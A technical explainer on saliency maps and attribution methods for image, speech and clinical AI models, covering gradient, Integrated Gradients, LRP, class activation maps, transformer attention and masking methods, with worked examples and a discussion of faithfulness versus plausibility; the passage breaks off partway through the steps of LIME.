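# Saliency maps and other explanations of image, speech and clinical AI models

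## What does a saliency map claim to show?

A saliency map is a picture laid over an AI model's input that marks the parts most important to the model's prediction. On photographs and medical scans, the marks are usually coloured patches, so many people call it a heat map. The colours represent an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. These parts can be pixels, words in a spoken sentence, or entries in a hospital record.

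Researchers want such scores because the models themselves are hard to interpret. A neural network computes a prediction from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. The chest radiograph network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 of these numbers, and nobody could find the reason for a diagnosis by inspecting that many.

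### Three predictions and their attributions

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability of pneumonia together with a heat map. One example is from a patient with pneumonia in several places. In the caption, a practising radiologist credits the model with detecting the disease in the left lower and right upper lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". A reader who accepts this concludes that the network found the disease and answered "pneumonia" because of it. Another radiograph in the paper shows a collapsed lung with a chest tube in place, and its caption credits the model with detecting the abnormal lung. Zech and colleagues later pointed out that chest tubes often appear in this dataset's images of collapsed lungs, so a network might learn to detect the tube. A heat map that highlights that side of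 the chest would be consistent with the network detecting either the lung or the tube.

In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) gave a speech model a recording of the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The model correctly predicted an action (increase), an object (heat) and a location (bedroom). The team then silenced one word at a time and measured how far the probability of each label fell.

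| Predicted label | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Silencing "bedroom" removes nearly all the probability of the right location. Pastor and colleagues conclude that the explanation is plausible and that one can trust the model for this prediction. Most of the table supports them, but some of the scores are odd. "The" scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action, and silencing "heat" removes about a third of the location's probability. The network may draw on the whole phrase, or a sudden gap in the sound may disrupt its prediction, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

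*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) illustrates attribution with the record of a woman with metastatic breast cancer. Twenty-four hours after her admission, the team's model estimated her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9%, and she died ten days after admission. Her record held 175,639 data points, from which the attribution highlighted notes about fluid and infection around the lungs, the antibiotics she received, and a nursing assessment that she was at high risk of pressure ulcers. The team suggests that a clinician could use such highlights to check whether a prediction rests on credible facts. For this example, however, they trained separate models for separate types of data, such as notes and nursing charts, because the same fact often appears in several places. The highlights are therefore evidence about those separate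 models, and only indirectly about a model that takes in the whole chart at once.

In all these cases, the reader infers that the marked part influenced the prediction, and then that the prediction deserves trust because an expert would have used the same part. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input influenced the model's decision more than others. That claim covers only influence, and judging whether the influence is medically sound takes medical knowledge.

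### What the scores refer to

A classifier gives every possible class a number, called the class score or logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Many attributions explain the class score rather than the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain that a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score of "cat" has fallen. Working with S_c keeps the analysis on the class in question.

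One image can therefore have as many maps as there are classes, including classes that the model rejects. *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) gives two examples involving consolidation, the filling of lung tissue that shows as a white area on a radiograph. In one image, the network gave a 99.9% probability that there was no consolidation, yet the map for consolidation still highlighted the collarbone and the diaphragm. In the other, the map marked a real consolidation, but the network gave it a probability of only 26.3% and so misclassified the image. The paper credits the heat map with finding the evidence that the classification missed. But a map only shows where the support for a class lies, however weak that support is. It is not a second diagnosis, and its bright areas are not always findings, as the first image shows.

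Many methods rely on the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each input value would change the class score. How they turn it into a map depends partly on the type of network. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, layer after layer, and produces grids of responses that still correspond roughly to positions in the image. A transformer cuts the input into pieces, such as patches of an image, and mixes information between them. Its attention weights set how much each piece takes from each other piece. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, caution that raw attention gives only a partial view of how information flows and may not match importance.

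A model receives sound either as a waveform, the sequence of measured values in a recording, or as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness showing energy. Researchers can reuse methods made for images on spectrograms, but most people cannot read a spectrogram, so Pastor and colleagues score words instead.

The usual measure of how well a medical model predicts is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance gives 0.5. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia, and the models of Rajkomar and colleagues reached 0.95 and 0.93 for deaths at two hospitals. The AUROC does not measure what a model relies on. Zech and colleagues pooled radiographs from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. When they ranked the cases by hospital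 alone, without using the images, the AUROC was 0.861.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, reliability and usefulness

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful or that it is plausible. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Poolpol and colleagues define it strictly for images, requiring an explanation to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a person expects to matter, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

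If a heat map of a breast MRI scan covers the tumour, but the model's prediction stays the same when someone masks the tumour (removes or replaces that part of the input), the map was plausible but unfaithful. Poolpol and colleagues warn of this situation, and their experiment with a transformer for breast MRI gives the warning some support. In the malignant scan they display, every method that explains a specific class marked the region of the lesion. Over the whole test set, however, the methods' results differed. In one test, the researchers started from an empty image and restored the patches that a method ranked highest. Grad-SAM's ranking brought the model's confidence back hardly faster than a random order did (0.525 against 0.505, where higher is better), while Grad-CAM's ranking reached 0.637. Grad-SAM did beat the random order when they deleted patches instead, so the verdict depends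 partly on the choice of test.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) report the opposite case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their heat maps frequently highlighted laterality markers, which show left and right on a radiograph. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The maps were therefore implausible, since no radiologist diagnoses COVID-19 from a laterality marker, but faithful, at least about the marker. They exposed a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used.

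This is a reason to be wary of reassurance from maps that highlight only the expected regions. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* reports that only a few of its heat maps for pneumonia highlighted areas outside the chest, and concludes that marks outside the lungs did not decide the predictions. That follows only if the maps are faithful to the model, and highlighting the expected regions is no evidence that they are. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports more cautiously that its maps highlighted tubes, wires and annotations along with relevant lung regions, which it describes as "possibly" reflecting shortcuts.

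Jacovi and Goldberg consider that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and argues that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, to check each other's understanding or to assign blame, but also to persuade, so the paper treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI as an ethical issue. Measuring whether maps match expert expectations still seems useful, provided that nobody reports the result as a measure of faithfulness.

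A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats the measurement under similar conditions. For example, two nearly identical recordings with the same prediction should receive nearly the same scores. Reliability is desirable but not enough on its own, because a method that always marked the centre of the image would be perfectly reliable and reveal nothing about the model.

An explanation is useful if people do their task better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented example to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A study may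 therefore find that heat maps help doctors, and so their patients, without providing evidence of how the model works.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess it, because judges who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they want it measured in degrees, not as a yes or no. Researchers have to use indirect tests such as masking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

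### One prediction or a whole model

The attributions above each explain one prediction, while other explanations describe a model's behaviour in general. Simonyan and colleagues made maps for single photographs, but in the same paper they also generated artificial images that gave a class as high a score as possible. These images show what the network has learned about the class without reference to any photograph. Averaging attributions over a dataset can also show general behaviour. Pastor and colleagues averaged their word scores over a test set of 3,793 recordings and found that the word "pause" was correctly linked to the action "deactivate" but also wrongly linked to "decrease", an error they might have missed in a single recording.

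Nearly all saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, computed for a finished model that was not built to explain itself. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose prediction comes from steps that people can read. Rajkomar and colleagues compared their neural networks with something close to this, a logistic regression that multiplies each of 28 factors by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so anyone with the weights can redo the calculation. It gave the woman with breast cancer a risk of 9.3%, based mainly on her albumin, blood urea nitrogen, pulse and white blood cell count. The regression was less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 at the hospitals where the neural networks reached 0.95 and 0.93.

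The claim that a model is inherently interpretable also needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers considered attention mechanisms inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. They would apply the same tests to models described as inherently interpretable as to post-hoc methods.

### An older meaning, and a short history

In vision research, "saliency map" has an older meaning, still in use: a map of the places in a picture that draw the human eye. Researchers record volunteers' eye movements and build models to predict where people will look, for instance so that video compression can save detail for those places. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) uses the term in this older sense and examines how neural networks predict gaze. Researchers can check a gaze map against recorded eye movements, but they have no such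 recording of the evidence a model used. An expert's outline of a tumour is not a substitute, because it shows where the disease is rather than what the model used.

The newer sense goes back largely to 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the class score to rank the pixels of a photograph; they credit a similar technique to a 2010 paper. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) instead covered parts of the image to see which ones mattered for the classification. From the start, Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects, because they expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on them. They entered the maps in an object-locating contest and had an error of 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%. This was a respectable result for a network that had learned only from image labels, without outlines of objects. It also encouraged people to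 judge a map by whether it highlights the right object.

Researchers in medical imaging adopted the maps with that expectation. In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues presented theirs as a way to localise disease, and within a year others had applied attributions to hospital records and to spectrograms of spoken digits. Work on speech progressed more slowly, and in 2023 Pastor and colleagues still described explanations for models of spoken language understanding as largely unexplored.

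## How are attributions computed from inside a network?

The gradient maps of 2013 require only an image, a trained network's weights and one backward pass through the network's layers. Most later methods either modify this gradient calculation or apply it to the network's intermediate results. The resulting maps look similar, but their values represent different quantities.

### The plain gradient and its variants

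Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant called the bias:

S_c = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + ... + w_n x_n + b

In this model, the size of w_i shows directly how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in the place of the weights (mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation). The plain gradient method therefore scores each pixel by

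|∂S_c/∂x_i|

at the image in question. A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three results. The result measures how sensitive the class score is to a pixel, and it doesn't tell us how much of the present score came from that pixel. For a speech model that takes in a waveform, the method gives one number per sound sample, which is why some researchers make the spectrogram calculation the first layer of the network.

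Gradient times input tries to measure the contribution instead. In a linear model, pixel i adds w_i x_i to the score, so the analogous quantity for a deep network is

x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point, because practitioners already inspect products of coefficients and feature values when they debug linear models. But if black has the value zero, a black pixel always scores zero, even when the network responds strongly to it. This is a problem for chest radiographs, where the air around a collapsed lung is dark and is what the network should detect.

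Both kinds of map tend to look speckled, since the gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient each time and takes the average:

average over noise ε of ∂S_c/∂x_i at x + ε

Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function if the signs of the gradients are kept. Another version of SmoothGrad averages absolute values, and its result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The user also has to choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the map speckled, while too much makes it describe how the network behaves on images quite unlike the one being explained.

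Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner map by changing the backward pass. Most convolutional networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was on, meaning its input was positive when the network processed the image. The older deconvolution method ignores whether the unit was on and passes back only positive values. Guided backpropagation passes a value back only if it is positive and the unit was on. The table shows what each rule passes to the layer below.

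| Unit during the prediction | Value arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| On | -2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Off | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gomez and Mouchère (2023) explain in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* that negative values are dropped because they belong to neurons that lower the score of the class. The resulting maps are crisp, but they no longer show the gradient of the network's function, and they omit the evidence against the class. Crispness is also a poor guide to quality, since these maps hardly change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

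### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that decided the outcome. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)

The output f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline input, which stands for missing information, is 0. Then f(2) = 1 and f(0) = 0, and x must be responsible for the whole difference because it is the only input. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Guided backpropagation also gives 0, because the ReLU is off. SmoothGrad gives a small nonzero value if the noise is wide enough to reach the slope, about 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1 and about 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

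Saturation occurs when the evidence for a class is so strong that slightly more or less of it doesn't change the network's output. The gradient may then vanish for the very features that led to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that every attribution method should pass a test they call sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

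Their own method, Integrated Gradients, passes it by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Let x' be the baseline. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at x' + α(x - x') dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) - f(0).

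This agreement holds in general and is known as completeness. The scores of all features add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

IG_1 + IG_2 + ... + IG_n = f(x) - f(x')

The proof uses the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output moves from f(x') to f(x), and the total change is the integral of the rate of change. That rate is a sum with one term per feature, (x_i - x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating each term gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to the total change.

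Without completeness, a score of 0.4 can only be compared with the other scores on the same map. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as grounding the magnitude and sign of attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to interpret attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for -3%. The method also exposed a fault in a related network, where several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The team traced this to an architecture that did not fully mix the atom features with the pair features.

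In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. In the saturation example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up and to use more steps if they don't. This check takes little computation, but it tests only the arithmetic, because scores can add up perfectly even when the baseline is useless.

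The baseline is difficult to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for one that contains no signal and scores near zero, and for photographs they choose a black image. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the resulting attributions would be full of artefacts from the alteration. The black image brings back the problem of dark pixels, because wherever the input equals the baseline, x_i - x'_i is zero and so is the attribution. One remedy, expected gradients, averages the calculation over many real examples used as baselines. Another starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

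Every smooth path from x' to x gives the same total, but different paths divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Take f = min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, x_1 is always the smaller of the two, so it receives the whole score of 1 and x_2 receives nothing. Switching the features from baseline to input one at a time and averaging over both orders, which is the idea behind SHAP, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", and I think that is right because x_1 was the limiting factor, but without x_2 the output would have been 0.

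### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. It begins with the whole score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the input. If unit i has the value x_i and a connection of weight w_ij to unit j, its contribution to j is z_ij = x_i w_ij. The epsilon rule gives unit i the relevance

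R_i = sum over j of [z_ij / (ε + sum of all contributions to j)] × R_j

So a unit that supplied three quarters of the input to j gets about three quarters of j's relevance. The small constant ε limits the relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 3 and -2.99, their sum is 0.01, and without ε the two inputs would get relevances of 300 and -299. With ε = 0.1 they get about 27.3 and -27.2. These are less extreme, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. Users often apply different rules to different layers, and Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations have given more faithful maps than any single rule.

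In one kind of network, the epsilon rule turns out to be an old acquaintance. If a ReLU network has no biases and ε is negligible, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that the relevance of an active unit j is its output a_j times the gradient ∂f/∂a_j, which is true at the final layer. Without a bias, a_j equals the sum of the contributions to j, so it cancels in the rule:

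R_i = sum over j of (x_i w_ij / a_j) × a_j × ∂f/∂a_j = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

The same relation then holds at each lower layer, down to the input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same attributions as the other two methods here, because the gradient of such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input. All three methods are then complete, so Sarpong and Commey are slightly too strict when they write that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions.

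Real networks have biases, which make the methods give different results. In the saturation example at x = 2, the hidden unit outputs 0, so the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant in the formula, and the epsilon rule attributes none of it to x. FullGrad explicitly adds the contributions of the biases, but this requires choosing where in the image to draw them.

Biases also explain a disagreement in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must have the same attributions. They show that LRP violates this with a pair of tiny networks:

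f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) - 1 - ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 - 1) - ReLU(x_2))

The two networks always give the same output, which is 1 at x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1. In f, the contributions to the last unit are 3 and -1, so LRP gives relevances of 1.5 and -0.5. In g, the contributions are 2 and -1, and so are the relevances. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and -0.5 for both networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* repeats that LRP lacks implementation invariance, whereas a table by Sarpong and Commey lists LRP as having it under "standard rules". Both can be right for different networks, since without biases LRP reduces to a gradient calculation, which is invariant, but the counterexample is the safer guide for the networks that people actually use.

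### Class activation maps

The methods above score every pixel. Class activation mapping (CAM) instead uses the channels near the end of a convolutional network. Each channel is the grid of responses from one filter, and filters this late in the network tend to respond to something more meaningful than a pixel. CAM requires a network that ends with average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean, followed by a linear layer.

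Let A_k(u, v) be the response of channel k at row u and column v of a grid with H rows and W columns. The network averages each channel, multiplies the average by the weight w_k of that channel for the class, and adds a bias b. The class score is therefore

z = b + sum over k of w_k × (1/HW) × sum over u, v of A_k(u, v)

The order of summation makes no difference, so one can combine the channels at each position first. This gives the class activation map:

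M(u, v) = sum over k of w_k A_k(u, v)

Adding up the map over all positions reproduces the sums in the score, apart from the division by HW and the bias. Hence

sum over u, v of M(u, v) = HW(z - b)

A small case with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid makes this concrete. The first channel is [[1, 0], [0, 3]] with weight 2, and the second is [[0, 2], [0, 0]] with weight -1. The map is

M = 2 × [[1, 0], [0, 3]] - [[0, 2], [0, 0]] = [[2, -2], [0, 6]]

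and its values add up to 6. The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so the class score less the bias is 2 × 1 - 0.5 = 1.5, and 4 × 1.5 is again 6.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarises, and not an independent measurement of the decision. Suppose a network gives pneumonia a high score and the map is bright over the left lung. Both come from the same numbers, which are added up to give the score and laid out on a grid to give the map, so the bright region isn't further evidence of pneumonia. If the network has misclassified a harmless shadow as pneumonia, the shadow will be bright on the map for the same reason that the score is high.

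The map adds the location of the evidence. In the example, swapping the 1 and the 3 in the first channel would move the brightest spot to the opposite corner without changing the score. A reader can therefore learn from the map, but not from the score, that the evidence lies on a chest tube. The location is coarse, however. The convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues reduces a radiograph of 320 × 320 pixels to a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth outlines in the finished picture come from enlarging this grid. Each cell also depends on pixels outside its square.

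### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Many networks have several layers between the last grid and the class score, and then there is no single weight w_k to use. Grad-CAM puts the average gradient in its place:

α_k = (1/HW) × sum over u, v of ∂z/∂A_k(u, v)

L(u, v) = ReLU(sum over k of α_k A_k(u, v))

The outer ReLU removes negative values, so the map shows only the support for the class. If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is w_k/HW at every position, and Grad-CAM becomes the positive part of the class activation map divided by HW. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs, where the two calculations differed by at most 0.0000153 on maps with a peak of 31.25. In the example above, Grad-CAM gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]. These values add up to 2 instead of 1.5 because the ReLU has removed the evidence against the class. A standard Grad-CAM map therefore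 doesn't satisfy the identity or show how much evidence there was against the class.

Averaging the gradient causes a more serious problem when the network's final layer has a separate weight for each position. For example, suppose a network has one channel, A = [[4, 4], [0, 0]], and final-layer weights [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Only the top left cell affects the score, which is 8 plus the bias. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives [[2, 2], [0, 0]] and marks the top right cell as brightly as the top left, even though the top right cell has a weight of zero.

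HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each response by the gradient at its own position before adding up the channels:

H(u, v) = sum over k of A_k(u, v) × ∂z/∂A_k(u, v)

In this example, HiResCAM gives [[8, 0], [0, 0]]. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM highlights locations the network used when the network is convolutional and ends in one fully connected layer. The paper also shows CT scans on which Grad-CAM gives the false impression that the model focused on the wrong organ. It notes that Grad-CAM's tendency to spread over more of an object may still help people who want to outline it.

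*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the same models, scans and abnormalities and found that their maps often differed. It concludes that Grad-CAM is wrong wherever it disagrees with HiResCAM. This is fair for networks covered by the proof, though "location" means a cell of the last grid. When more layers follow the grid, HiResCAM is gradient times input applied partway through the network, and saturation can make its maps misleading too.

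This family has many other members. Grad-CAM++ changes the weighting so that several objects of the same class show up, and LayerCAM combines maps from several layers to get finer detail. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use masking instead of gradients to find each channel's weight, which takes about one extra run of the network per channel. Eigen-CAM takes the dominant pattern in the channels without using the class, so it draws the same map for every class.

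### Attention in transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, called a token, instead of computing a grid of filter responses that could be pooled. It usually adds a classification token that gathers information for the final prediction. The vision transformer of Chapagai and colleagues divides a radiograph into a 20 × 20 grid of patches, so it processes 401 tokens, including the classification token. In each layer, each token draws on all the tokens using attention weights that add up to 1.

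Last-layer attention uses the weights with which the classification token draws on the patches in the final layer:

a = softmax(q K^T / √d)

The vector q, the "query", comes from the classification token, K holds a "key" for each token, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, with high weights for patches whose keys match the query. Gomez and Mouchère note that researchers have proposed these weights as an explanation of a transformer's prediction. The map requires no extra computation, because the network already computes the weights.

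Its weakness is that by the final layer, a patch's token no longer describes that patch alone. Attention rollout follows the mixing back through all the layers. It multiplies their attention matrices, after averaging each with the identity matrix I to represent the part of a token that bypasses the attention step:

rollout = (A_L + I)/2 × ... × (A_2 + I)/2 × (A_1 + I)/2

Suppose there are two patches and two layers. In the first layer, the classification token attends equally to both patches, and both patches attend only to patch 2. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to patch 1. Last-layer attention assigns all the weight to patch 1. Rollout assigns 0.25 to the classification token and 0.375 to each patch, because half of what patch 1 passed on had come from patch 2.

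Neither formula contains a class score. The network computes its attention weights from the image before the final layer converts the classification token into one score per class. A chest model with 14 findings therefore has 14 class activation maps but only one last-layer attention map and one rollout. The attention map can't explain why the model reported fluid rather than a collapsed lung. It also can't show evidence against a finding, because attention weights are never negative. Sarpong and Commey add that different attention patterns can lead to nearly identical predictions, so the model's output doesn't determine the weights.

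Gradient-weighted attention brings the class in. For each attention weight A, one computes how the class score would change if the weight changed, keeps the positive values and multiplies:

A × ReLU(∂z/∂A)

Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout count an attention link only if strengthening it would raise the score of the chosen class. Grad-SAM combines the weighted attention maps directly, while gradient attention rollout uses them in the rollout calculation. A version of LRP for transformers passes the class score back through the attention steps and the other layers, keeping the total unchanged.

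One can also apply Grad-CAM to a transformer by treating the patch tokens of a late layer as the grid. The formula is almost the same, but the class activation identity no longer holds, because the class score comes from the classification token rather than an average of the patches. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this case either, and HiResCAM performed worse than Grad-CAM in the breast MRI tests of Poolpol and colleagues.

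Poolpol and colleagues' model for three-dimensional MRI scans processes each slice with one transformer and combines the slices with another, so raw attention in the first shows only where to look within a slice. The team therefore multiplied each slice's attention map by the attention that the second transformer gave to that slice. The gradient methods did not need this step because they start from the final prediction and work back through both transformers.

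### What researchers use on recent models

I know of no count of how often people use each method, but studies from 2026 give a reasonable idea of which ones they use on medical images. Poolpol and colleagues, whose model uses the recent image transformer DINOv3, compared last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout, its variant GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Chapagai and colleagues used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP for both a convolutional network and a transformer. They computed the SHAP values with expected gradients, a method closely related to Integrated Gradients, using 50 radiographs as baselines. Sarpong and Commey call Integrated Gradients the most widely used method of its kind and describe rollout and LRP for transformers as standard.

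The methods have thus changed more slowly than the models. Grad-CAM remains the usual choice for convolutional networks and a common one for transformers, although its simplest justification, the class activation identity, applies only to networks whose final layers have a particular form. All the methods in this section also require access to a model's gradients, activations or attention weights. The model's developer has this access, but a hospital or researcher who can only send inputs to a commercial system and receive predictions does not.

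## How are attributions computed by changing the input?

Many attribution methods change a model's input and record how the output changes. They don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on commercial systems. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that remove parts of the input. These methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they measure, and how they turn the measurements into one score per part.

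### Occlusion

Occlusion masks one part at a time. The score of part i is the resulting drop in the output:

f(x) - f(x with part i replaced by a neutral value)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a picture of a car, the text on the car produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The part of an image that produces the strongest response inside a network may therefore not be the part that most affects the output.

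Occlusion takes one model run for each position of the occluding window, plus one for the intact image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a window 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time over images of 224 × 224 pixels. That gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in total.

Redundant evidence is a problem for this method. Suppose a model uses two features, and its output is 0 when both are missing and 1 when both are present. With only one feature present, the output is 1 if either feature suffices (OR) and 0 if the model needs both (AND).

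| Features present | Output under OR | Output under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion starts from the bottom row, where both features are present, and removes one feature at a time. Under OR the output stays at 1, so both features score 0, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Under AND the output falls to 0 whichever feature is removed, so both score 1 and the scores add up to twice the change in output. If a network can recognise a collapsed lung from either the dark air around it or the chest tube, an occlusion map may mark neither.

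### RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, masks many parts at once in random combinations. It draws a small grid of zeros and ones (7 × 7 in their experiments), enlarges it smoothly to cover the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. The model then scores the masked image. After N masks, the importance of a pixel is

1/(N × p) × sum over masks M of f(x × M) × M(pixel)

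where p is the average value of a mask, here 0.5. This is roughly the average output over the masks that kept the pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and they acknowledge that the method is computationally heavy and sometimes gives noisy maps. On a photograph of several sheep that a network partly classified as "cow", the map showed that it had confused the black sheep with a cow.

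Because the score is an average output, not a change in output, even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive score. In the two-feature model, each feature scores 1 under OR, and an irrelevant third feature scores 0.75. Under AND, the scores are 0.5 and 0.25. The useful features score 0.25 higher than the irrelevant one in both cases, so the contrast within the map doesn't show whether the model computes OR or AND.

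### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one input:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make many copies of the image with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. Write z_i = 1 if a copy keeps superpixel i and z_i = 0 if not.
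3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight π = exp(-D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Choose the coefficients of g(z) = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + ... + b_d z_d that minimise the sum of π × (f(copy) - g(z))² over all copies.

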